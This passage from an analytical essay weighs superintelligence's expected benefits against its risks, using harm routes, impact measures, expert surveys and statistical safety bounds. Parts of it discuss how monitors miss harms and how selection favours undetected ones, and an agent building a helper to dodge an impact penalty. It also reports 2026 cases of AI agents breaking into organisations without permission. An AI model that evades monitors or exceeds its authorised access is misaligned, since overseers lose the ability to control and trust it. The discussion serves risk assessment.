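For example, suppose a new medicine takes 12 years: 4 for discovery and 8 for trials, approval and manufacture. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster, the total falls by only about a third, to just over 8 years. Companies could also develop ten times as many medicines at once, which would be a great benefit. But where each discovery depends on the results of the last trial, a decade has room for only one round of trials. Compressing a century of medical progress into a decade therefore requires much faster trials as well as more ideas.

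The history of the drug industry is also evidence against the idea that better science quickly produces more medicines. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. During that time, chemists learned to make and test compounds far faster, and sequencing became vastly cheaper. The paper attributes the decline to several causes, including more cautious regulators and the growing stock of effective older drugs that each new drug has to improve on.

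Amodei accepts that trials are slow, but he thinks one reason is that most new drugs hardly work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect could pass quickly, as the Covid vaccines did. This is a good argument for infections and many cancers, but it works less well for ageing. A trial that tests whether treated 60-year-olds outlive untreated ones will take decades. Regulators could agree to judge by something that changes sooner, such as a blood test, but it would still take decades to be sure that a better result means a longer life.

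Delivering a treatment takes time even after it has been shown to work. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996. WHO estimates that HIV deaths fell by 62 per cent between 2000 and 2023, while *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* estimates a fall of 44 per cent, with about 830,000 people still dying of HIV in 2023. The drugs were expensive at first and patients have to take them for life, so a single cheap injection might spread much faster. But even if a superintelligence developed one, people might not want it and governments might not buy it.

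### An estimate by year

These considerations fit into a simple formula. For any year after superintelligence arrives,

averted deaths = yearly deaths × share addressable × success × reach.

The share addressable is the fraction of deaths that better medicine could in principle prevent. Success is the fraction of those deaths for which a working treatment exists by that year, and reach is the fraction of people needing the treatment who get it. Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, cause about 75 per cent of deaths, and adding some infections brings the share addressable to perhaps 80 per cent. The other inputs below are invented, one set for an assessor who expects severe bottlenecks and another for one who agrees with Amodei. Both sets assume that deaths would otherwise stay at 60 million a year.

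| Years after arrival | Slow case: success × reach | Deaths averted that year | Fast case: success × reach | Deaths averted that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.5 million (1%) | 0.50 × 0.30 | 7 million (12%) |
| 10 | 0.30 × 0.30 | 4 million (7%) | 0.90 × 0.60 | 26 million (43%) |
| 20 | 0.60 × 0.60 | 17 million (29%) | 0.95 × 0.90 | 41 million (68%) |

In the fast case, superintelligence prevents most of that year's deaths by the twentieth year, but not by the tenth. If the numbers rise steadily between the years shown, the fast case averts about 436 million of the 1.2 billion deaths over the whole twenty years, or 36 per cent, and the slow case about 121 million, or 10 per cent. Anyone who claims that superintelligence would prevent most deaths therefore has to say by when.

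An assessor who uses this formula may forget to subtract the baseline. If ordinary medicine would avert 5 million deaths a year by the twentieth year, the slow case prevents 12 million additional deaths that year, not 17 million. She may also count a postponed death as one that never happens. Someone whose cancer the system cures in year 8 may die of a stroke in year 15, and then deaths in year 15 are higher than the table implies. Measuring in life-years avoids this problem, because the cure is counted as seven years of life gained.

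The third mistake is to multiply averages when success and reach are correlated. Suppose half of all deaths come from diseases with 90 per cent success and half from diseases with 30 per cent, and that reach is also 90 per cent for one half and 30 per cent for the other. Average success and average reach are both 60 per cent, and multiplying them suggests that treatment prevents 36 per cent of deaths. The true figure is 45 per cent if the diseases with higher success also have higher reach, and 27 per cent if they have lower reach. Estimating each disease separately avoids the error.

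### What AI has averted so far

The record of existing AI systems helps show how much must happen before a promising discovery saves a life. It cannot set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do, because existing systems are much weaker.

One of the clearest cases is baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In February 2020 researchers at the company BenevolentAI used machine learning to search existing medicines for ones that might help against Covid, and picked it out. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2022), in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19*, tested it on 8,156 patients in Britain. Within 28 days, 12 per cent of the patients assigned to the drug had died, against 14 per cent of those given only the usual care. Before rounding, the difference is roughly one death fewer for every 80 patients, although the margin of error comes close to including no effect.

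These deaths were measured, which makes the result far more valuable than a forecast. It is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system, so someone might well have tried baricitinib without BenevolentAI, just as Eve would have taken Bob's golf clubs without Alice. In that case, AI prevented only the additional deaths that would have occurred if doctors had started using the drug later.

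The evidence is at an earlier stage for a drug that AI helped to invent. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that targets it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. The result is a reason to run a larger trial, but it gives no basis for adding averted deaths to the total.

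Defenders of computer systems can show results sooner, because a software repair needs no clinical trial. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA finished a contest in which AI systems searched large programs for flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These results don't show how much harm the repairs prevented, because most flaws never lead to an attack and nobody knows which of these would have.

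In July 2025, Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to Google, only attackers had known about the flaw, and they were about to exploit it. If so, the agent probably prevented real attacks, but outsiders have to rely on Google's account of what the attackers intended. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and AI agents have broken into systems without permission, so the benefit to defenders is only part of the comparison.

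This evidence makes it credible that AI can find useful treatments and repair flaws, and that people can verify the results. It falls far short of showing that AI prevents most harm. The claim that AI could prevent most of the 60 million deaths a year depends on forecasts about ageing, trials and delivery, and the strongest of those forecasts come from people who are building the technology or assuming its success.

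### Catastrophes that have not happened yet

The yearly toll leaves out future disasters that a superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence, whose goals fit human interests, could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and warn of the consequences of major decisions.

Disasters of a familiar size add little to the average yearly death toll. WHO estimates that Covid directly killed 5.3 million people in 2020 and 9.4 million in 2021. A pandemic on that scale once every thirty years would average about half a million deaths a year, less than 1 per cent of the number of people who die in an ordinary year. Preventing catastrophes is a major benefit only if some of them could be far worse than Covid.

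For those extreme cases, the value of averting one catastrophe depends on which others might happen. Suppose humanity faces a 10 per cent chance of extinction from a pandemic this century and an independent 60 per cent chance of extinction from war. Its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent. Removing only the pandemic risk raises this to 40 per cent, a gain of 4 percentage points rather than 10, because war would still cause extinction in 60 per cent of the futures where the pandemic was averted. Removing only the war risk raises survival to 90 per cent, a gain of 54 points. Removing both raises it to 100 per cent, a gain of 64 points, which is more than the 58 points from adding the separate gains.

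An assessor who values preventing each catastrophe as if it were the only risk will therefore overstate the benefit of a narrow safeguard. If she accounts for all the risks but adds up the benefits of removing each one alone, she will understate the benefit of a system that removes them all. Superintelligence might be such a system, but only if it handles every major risk, including those it creates.

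In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) studied the related problem of which catastrophes a society should pay to avert when each would destroy part of what people consume and each remedy is expensive. They found that even if every remedy is worth its cost by itself, buying all of them may be a mistake. Measured by their effect on welfare, the benefits add up while the costs multiply, because people who have already given up a large part of their consumption find the next sacrifice more painful. A set of remedies is worth buying if 1 plus the sum of the benefits is greater than the product of (1 + cost) across all the remedies in the set.

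Suppose there are two catastrophes, and averting each has a benefit of 1.0 and a cost of 0.8. Averting neither scores 1. Averting one scores 2.0 / 1.8 = 1.11, so it is worth doing, but averting both scores 3.0 / (1.8 × 1.8) = 0.93, which is worse than averting neither. A single technology that averted both for a total cost of 0.8 would score 3.0 / 1.8 = 1.67. This is an argument for a general remedy such as superintelligence over a collection of specialized ones. However, the cost in this example is money, whereas the main harm from superintelligence may be another catastrophe, which would have to be counted with the others.

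McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, puts superintelligence on that list and asks how the total risk depends on when it arrives. He distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with a new technology. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and the creation of superintelligence is a step risk.

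He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. For the other risks, he uses Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes combined. Together with the remaining state risks, these add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year. If state risks are the only other risks counted, a year's delay therefore removes over 300 times as much risk as it adds.

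Other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen dangers another 1 in 30, and other man-made dangers 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. He concludes that an earlier superintelligence might lower total risk if the other technologies are more dangerous than AI or becoming so. A superintelligence that comes first and goes well can protect people from the other technologies, but if it comes last, people have to survive all of them and then AI. Where possible, he prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

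A one-year delay exposes people to only one more year of the other dangers, so comparing the 8 per cent risk over a century with 10 per cent is less useful than it seems. Spread evenly over the century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 points a year, far less than the 1-point reduction that McAleese expects from a year of safety research. Even 0.08 points overstates the risk that the delay adds, since only a superintelligence that turns out well would remove the other dangers. Delay therefore reduces total risk on his numbers, even when he includes the new technologies.

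McAleese calls his numbers rough and aims only to be right to within a factor of ten. That is enough for the state risks, where the margin is a factor of 300, but hardly enough for the new technologies, where it is about 12. If most of the 8 per cent risk fell within the next decade, a year's delay could add as much as 0.8 percentage points, and a small error in his guess about safety research would reverse his conclusion. He also measures only existential risk, so his total leaves out the 60 million people who die in an ordinary year.

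## Estimating the harm that comes from its own existence

McAleese's 50 per cent was a single guess about a catastrophe that could happen in several ways. To check such a guess, an assessor needs to know which ways it covers, because a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

### Five routes to harm

Suppose the islanders ask their system to reduce deaths. It might learn the wrong goal and reduce the number of recorded deaths by stopping doctors from reporting them. An islander might misuse it to make a virus that kills his enemies. Even with the right goal, it might mistakenly approve a vaccine that weakens the heart twenty years later. Running it might also have side effects, such as a data centre draining the water the farms need. It might also concentrate power. If it obeys only its owner, he could make himself ruler for life, followed by successors whom nobody could ever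 remove.

Good goals would protect the islanders from only some of these harms. A system whose goals matched theirs exactly could still make errors and drain the wells, and a perfectly obedient system would make misuse and tyranny easier. A count of deaths could also miss the harm of tyranny, because the owner might kill nobody. Yet permanent tyranny over all of humanity could be an existential catastrophe.

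Adding the separate risks together can overstate the total, because the routes may overlap. If each of the five routes has a 2 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the total is 9.6 per cent if the chances are independent, but could be as low as 2 per cent if all five depend on the same thing, such as a reckless developer.

### Could it keep its own side effects in check?

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that no superintelligence could do this, even if it wanted to. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, set it out for a wider audience in *The Control Problem* (2023). The argument is called substrate needs convergence, where a substrate is the material that something is made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a summary of the theory, nobody can build a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life, even in principle.

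Ellen's argument applies only to a "self-sufficient" superintelligence, meaning machinery that learns and needs no humans to run, repair or replace its parts. That machinery includes the mines, chip factories and power stations as well as the computers. Ellen expects companies to automate the work of human miners and engineers because machines will do it more cheaply. That is plausible, but it makes self-sufficiency partly a matter of choice, and the argument would not apply if a law kept people in the supply chain.

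Ellen also claims that nobody can establish a reliable upper bound on the chance that such machinery eventually kills everyone. Ellen thinks this is reason enough never to build it, but being unable to bound the risk doesn't show that the risk is high. Ellen's stronger claim, that the chance approaches certainty, rests on four premises.

The first premise is that machines and living things need different conditions. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, and chips run best in the cold, while people need to stay near room temperature. Ellen treats temperature as an easy case because anyone can measure it, and expects countless subtler differences. One reader of the post replied that machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that very different organisms have become partners before. Defenders answer that some machines would always stay on Earth, because leaving takes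 a lot of resources, and that those machines will multiply.

Two things can have different needs and still coexist. Chip factories, for example, melt silicon close to where their workers eat. The danger comes when machinery uses so much land, water or air that too little remains for people. This premise therefore depends on the others to explain why nothing would stop the machinery from growing that much.

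The second premise is that any controller can deal with only part of its own effects. Ellen breaks control into five steps: detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with the controller's goal, and correct the difference. The controller fails to handle some effects at every step. If it handled 90 per cent of its important effects at each step, and the losses were independent, it would control only 59 per cent of them overall. At 99.9 per cent a step, it would control 99.5 per cent.

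Hardly anyone disputes that some effects would escape control. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control needed. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a neutral 2024 summary, explains the difficulty by comparing a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. Gas atoms move chaotically, but their movements average out, so physicists can predict the pressure. With three bodies, a tiny error in the starting positions grows until the forecast is useless. If the world behaves more like the three bodies, better models will not help for long.

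However, control does not always require a long forecast. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, because it measures the temperature and responds. The same approach can work on a global scale, as when governments phased out refrigerants that had damaged the ozone layer for years before anyone noticed. This approach fails when nobody measures the effect, or when the damage becomes irreversible before anyone does. The second premise is therefore strongest for slow, invisible harms that become irreversible.

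### What selection adds

Under the third premise, leftover errors produce a trend, because the machinery has to keep replacing worn-out parts and keeps learning new code. Suppose a scheduling program in a chip factory happens, through some quirk, to order more of the computers that run it. Nobody planned this and the program has no goal of spreading, but there will soon be more copies of it. Ellen compares such code to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of cats. The cats then eat the rats and spread the parasite.

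The obvious reply is that a superintelligence would check its own parts. A reader responding to *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a shorter version of Ellen's post, suggests using checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Many copies of the system could also inspect one another and shut down any copy that had become corrupted. The reader argues that corruption would then practically never last, even over astronomical periods.

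Ellen replies that these methods work for flipped bits but not for viruses, a neural network's mistakes or interactions across an automated economy. This seems partly right. A checksum shows that code has changed, but a learning system changes its code by design, and no checksum can distinguish a good update from a harmful one. But the system could lock its goals and monitors and allow learning only elsewhere. Ellen would then have to explain how the unlocked parts could cause lasting harm without the monitors detecting it.

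Ellen's best answer is that monitoring selects for harms that the monitors cannot see. Suppose three monitors each miss 1 harmful change in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a million. But if they all use the same sensors, which cannot detect 1 harmful change in 1,000, at least that fraction will get through no matter how many monitors the system adds. If one undetected program doubled every month, there would be over a billion copies after thirty months. By then its effects might be large enough to notice even if the program itself was still undetected, so again much depends on whether anyone could still reverse those effects.

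Another reader pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups and wide safety margins. The defenders cite Boeing as a counterexample, because a 737 Max lost a door panel in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. They add that backups suit code that stays the same, but a learning system's code keeps changing. The Boeing case shows that small mistakes can get past several layers of checking. But safety margins are meant to limit the harm from such mistakes, and in this case the aircraft landed and nobody died.

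Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, questions whether selection has to produce dangerous machines. He summarises a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich in answer to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition would breed selfish AIs. Boudry offers dogs as a counterexample. They vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet most are friendly because breeders choose which ones reproduce. He thinks AI is similar, since people decide which systems to develop and release, but he agrees that letting superintelligent AIs compete without people selecting among them would be dangerous.

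In Landry's scenario, humans are no longer the breeder, so Boudry's reply applies only if a well-meaning superintelligence could take over that role. Ellen doubts that it could, because even a single system has many parts that multiply at different rates. A superintelligent breeder would still have an advantage over a human one, who can judge a dog only by how it looks and behaves.

Some of Ellen's friends in technical safety object that evolution is slow, since it took about four billion years to produce humans. In *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, Ellen replies that machines can copy code across the planet in seconds and might build new hardware in days, while a human generation takes about two decades. Learning also produces new variants that are far from random. *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025) adds that selection acts through every physical effect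 of the machinery, whereas control acts only through what its computers process. But fast copying also lets the monitors send out a repair as quickly as a fault spreads.

### Does the harm have to accumulate?

The fourth premise is that the uncontrolled effects build up until people can no longer live on Earth. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen lists reasons to expect it to be quick but gives no calculation to support the 500-year estimate. "Long term" also means decades or centuries in *The Control Problem* but, according to Ellen, over a thousand years in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*.

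Small risks do accumulate, but at very different speeds. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of one within 500 years is 39 per cent. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it is 5 per cent. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century as the system learns, the total chance stays below about 18 per cent however long the system runs. Landry and Ellen's case depends on the annual risk not falling like this. They argue that it cannot, because each gain in intelligence adds parts whose interactions create new risks.

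Participants in the debate have put this into a formula, *y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*. Here *x* is the system's capability, *y* is its net effect on the world, *a* sets how fast control grows with capability, and *b* sets how fast the need for control grows. If *b* is greater than *a*, the net effect is negative whenever *x* is above 1, but this result depends on giving both terms equal weight. If the first term is multiplied by 1,000, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the net effect stays positive until *x* reaches 1,000. So even if the need for control grows faster than control does, the system may do more good than harm over a wide range of capability.

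*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators from Ellen's side, agrees that nobody has yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation, though Landry has formalised his reasoning in a language of his own. The project hoped to build a simple model of "hashiness", or how thoroughly a process mixes information, with the researcher Anders Sandberg. In a very hashy process, changing one detail of the input scrambles the whole output, so a controller could hardly tell safe actions from lethal ones in advance. Such a model could show which kinds of world are uncontrollable, but somebody would still have to show that ours is one of them.

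The lack of a proof does not refute the argument, and Ellen rightly notes that other fields took years to accept impossibility results. But a claim that extinction is inevitable needs more support than a claim that it is possible. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* aims only to make the argument plausible. Ellen and the paper's author agree that the argument depends on whether the control needed always exceeds the control available, but neither has shown that it does. An assessor can reasonably use the argument to add a slow, growing hazard to her estimate for self-sufficient machinery, without treating that hazard as certain.

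Even if Landry were entirely right, that would not settle the comparison. Suppose a superintelligence ended ageing at once, as Bostrom assumes, and its side effects killed everyone 500 years later. At Bostrom's annual risk of death of 1/1,400, people alive at the launch would live another 420 years on average, compared with 40 in his baseline. If only those people count, building it would be better as long as extinction took more than about 41 years. If future generations count too, the harm from extinction could outweigh those extra years of life.

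Timing also matters for another reply. An aligned superintelligence, on this view, would notice the danger, work for a few decades and then switch itself off. Defenders object that this assumes it stays aligned and has no other goal it would rather pursue. The objection is fair, but the system would have to stay aligned only for those decades. In the fast case of the earlier estimate, twenty years were enough to avert about 436 million deaths.

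### What the computability result proves

People who think superintelligence is uncontrollable often cite a theorem that may seem to prove it. The theorem comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2021. It builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

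Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that someone has a perfect harm-checker, which correctly determines whether running any given program on any given input will harm humans. They then describe a program that runs another program, assumed to be harmless in itself, and harms humans if that inner program ever stops. The combined program is harmful exactly when the inner program stops, so a perfect harm-checker could solve the halting problem for any inner program. Turing showed that nothing can do that, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

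The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program. Containing it would mean deciding whether whatever it runs is harmful, and no procedure can do that in every case.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that must be right every time. Yampolskiy, himself a pessimist, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it holds only for arbitrary programs. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. The theorem shows that every checker must fail on some programs, but it does not show how common those programs are, whether the one a developer wants to run is among them, or how likely harm is.

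A checker may also answer "not sure". Suppose a developer has 1,000 possible designs, and a cautious checker approves 10, rejects 300 and cannot decide about the other 690. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, and the developer needs only one of the 10 approved designs. She could also ask a narrower question, such as whether the program will do harm within its first trillion steps. A procedure could in principle answer that by simulating those steps, although nobody is close to being able to simulate the people the program would affect.

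Ellen's definition of general AI makes the theorem more relevant in practice, because it describes a system that can rewrite itself so freely that its algorithm is "effectively arbitrary". A checker that approved one version might not be able to judge the next. A developer could respond by limiting how the system may change, though this would make it somewhat less capable. But nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave even before it changes, and that practical difficulty is better evidence of danger than the theorem is.

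Other impossibility arguments depend on demanding standards. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. No hospital meets that standard, yet hospitals save more people than they kill. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument Yampolskiy gave on a podcast, in which permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. A system with many bugs would be safe enough if none of them were catastrophic. Yampolskiy is right, though, that nobody gets a second chance after extinction, so the standard for catastrophic bugs has to be far stricter than for ordinary software.

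### Measuring side effects

Other researchers have tried to make AI systems avoid side effects by penalizing those effects. The penalty requires a measure of how much an action changes the world, and therefore a baseline for comparison.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one such measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It compares the situations that an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss:

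penalty = average over all situations *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0),

where *R* is higher the more quickly the agent can get from one situation to the other. The agent's score is its ordinary reward minus the penalty times a weight.

In one test, an agent in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, had to get past a box to reach its goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where the agent could never get it out. A slightly longer route pushed the box somewhere the agent could move it back from. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal took the short route. An agent with the penalty took the longer one, even though nobody had programmed it to treat boxes or corners as important. Suppose ten arrangements would have remained reachable if the agent had done nothing, but only six after it cornered the box. Ignoring travel time, the penalty would be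 4/10, which with a weight of 10 takes 4 points off the score, enough to justify a detour that loses 2 points.

The choice of baseline caused a problem here too. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acts, an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A medical system with that baseline might cure a patient and then let him die for the same reason. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent gained nothing by breaking the vase once it was safe.

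In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner and colleagues gave an agent a set of extra goals, which could be random, and penalised any action that changed how well the agent could achieve those goals compared with doing nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power. In one gridworld, the agent left its off-switch alone even though disabling it would have let it finish the task.

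Later work had some success in larger worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and colleagues used a game in which patterns grow and spread, so that one careless move can destroy things far away. A single random extra goal was enough to reduce side effects considerably while the agent still did its job. But David Lindner and colleagues, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), stress how much depends on the designer's choice of baseline, measure and weight. In *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), Stuart Armstrong found that an agent could build a helper to do the damage and then restrict its own abilities to keep the penalty low.

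These experiments show that designers can get an agent to avoid side effects without listing each one. They are less reassuring about Ellen's second premise, because an agent can count a lost possibility only if its model of the world includes it, and in the gridworld the model included everything. Penalizing side effects also conflicts with the purpose of building a superintelligence. A penalty strong enough to prevent every large change would prevent the agent from ending most disease, unless the designers exempted that change.

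### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2026 AI agents caused unauthorised harm outside simulations. The break-ins that KTVU listed, at Hugging Face and three other organisations, compromised computer security, and people had to trace and repair the intrusions. Nobody has reported a death from these break-ins or from the OpenAI model's unplanned internet access in September.

These incidents have so far added no deaths to the harm caused. They matter mainly as evidence. Suppose an assessor had been 80 per cent confident that developers could keep their agents within authorised limits. She thought such incidents had a 5 per cent chance of happening in a year if she was right and a 60 per cent chance if she was wrong. After seeing them, she should be only 25 per cent confident. That does not mean a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, because breaking into a company is much easier than overpowering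 humanity. But she can no longer assume that an agent will stay within its limits just because its developers intended it to.

### What experts estimate

Nobody can observe how often superintelligence causes a catastrophe, so many assessors turn to surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those invited. Different groups received different versions of the question. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

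| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 researchers (Grace) | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 655 researchers (Grace) | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 researchers (Grace) | Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists (Karger) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
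| Superforecasters (Karger) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

In the third row, researchers asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about AI causing either outcome in any way. This is inconsistent, because one route cannot be more likely than all the routes together. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the wording probably accounts for much of the gap. Assessors should therefore be cautious with such surveys, since a difference between 5 and 10 per cent may reflect the question more than the risk.

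The surveys also measure different events. Grace and colleagues included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, while Karger and colleagues asked separately about extinction. Neither asked for the probability of catastrophe if someone builds a superintelligence, which is the number to use in the comparison. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe by 2100 and a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by then should put the risk at 10 per cent if superintelligence is built, assuming all the risk comes from superintelligence.

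More discussion does not seem to bring the estimates together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate for weeks. By the end, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. All three studies predate the incidents of 2026, so none of them measures how experts responded to those incidents.

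Because the estimates are so far apart, the choice of average matters a great deal. In the first row of the table the median is 5 per cent, but the mean is about 16 per cent because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If an assessor considers every respondent equally credible, the mean is the natural choice for calculating an expected value. If she suspects that the extreme answers are careless, she may prefer the median. If these figures are taken as the chance that all 8 billion people die, the expected number of deaths is 400 million with the median and about 1.3 billion with the mean. With the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent it is about 30 million, roughly half the number of people who die in an ordinary year.

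## Bounding the chance of a rare catastrophic mistake

Because experts disagree this much, an assessor might prefer to judge a system by its past performance. This works well for common harms but badly for catastrophes, because good average performance is weak evidence about the worst case.

Suppose the islanders have run two medical systems for ten years. The steady system kills exactly one patient a year. The risky system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 10,000 islanders, and otherwise does no harm. Each causes one death a year in expectation. But after ten years the steady system has ten deaths on its record, while the risky system has a 99.9 per cent chance of having no deaths. Anyone who chose by the record would almost certainly pick the risky system, even though it can kill everyone.

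### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has gone through *n* independent trials without a failure, and each trial had the same unknown chance *p* of failing. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, which by convention means less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

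For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so after *n* clean trials the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths could still have a death rate of 1 in 100. To show that a system's annual risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, the islanders would need about 30,000 clean system-years, such as 1,000 systems running for 30 years each.

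The true rate may be far below the bound. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* trials without a failure she would put the chance that the next one fails at 1/(*n* + 2), about a third of the bound. She may have good reasons to expect an even lower risk, such as knowing how the system works, but her conclusion would then depend more on those reasons than on the record. For extinction, any record we have will show no failures, because nobody would be left to record one.

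### What 271 million miles can show

Self-driving cars show how long this kind of proof takes. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock started from the American traffic death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20 per cent lower, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. An 80 per cent chance would take 11 billion miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 500 years to cover. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 161 million miles.

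Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has passed that distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed study of its cars, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The largest reduction, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

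That study came from Waymo, but IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, has reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found 68 per cent fewer of these than among human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, which companies need not disclose.

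Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company has not driven far enough to isolate fatal crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo's death rate is no higher than theirs.

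Waymo's figures for Atlanta show the same problem on a smaller scale. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its first 5.4 million miles there, while typical drivers would have had about 1.2. But a fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance (e^(−1.2)) of having none. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there, still with no such crash. Typical drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. That chance falls to 5 per cent when the expected number of crashes is three.

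So there is strong evidence that Waymo prevents injuries, but still little evidence about deaths. Assessing superintelligence is much harder because the failure an assessor cares about most should be far rarer than a fatal crash, and she can't wait for a few to happen.

### Many launches and many copies

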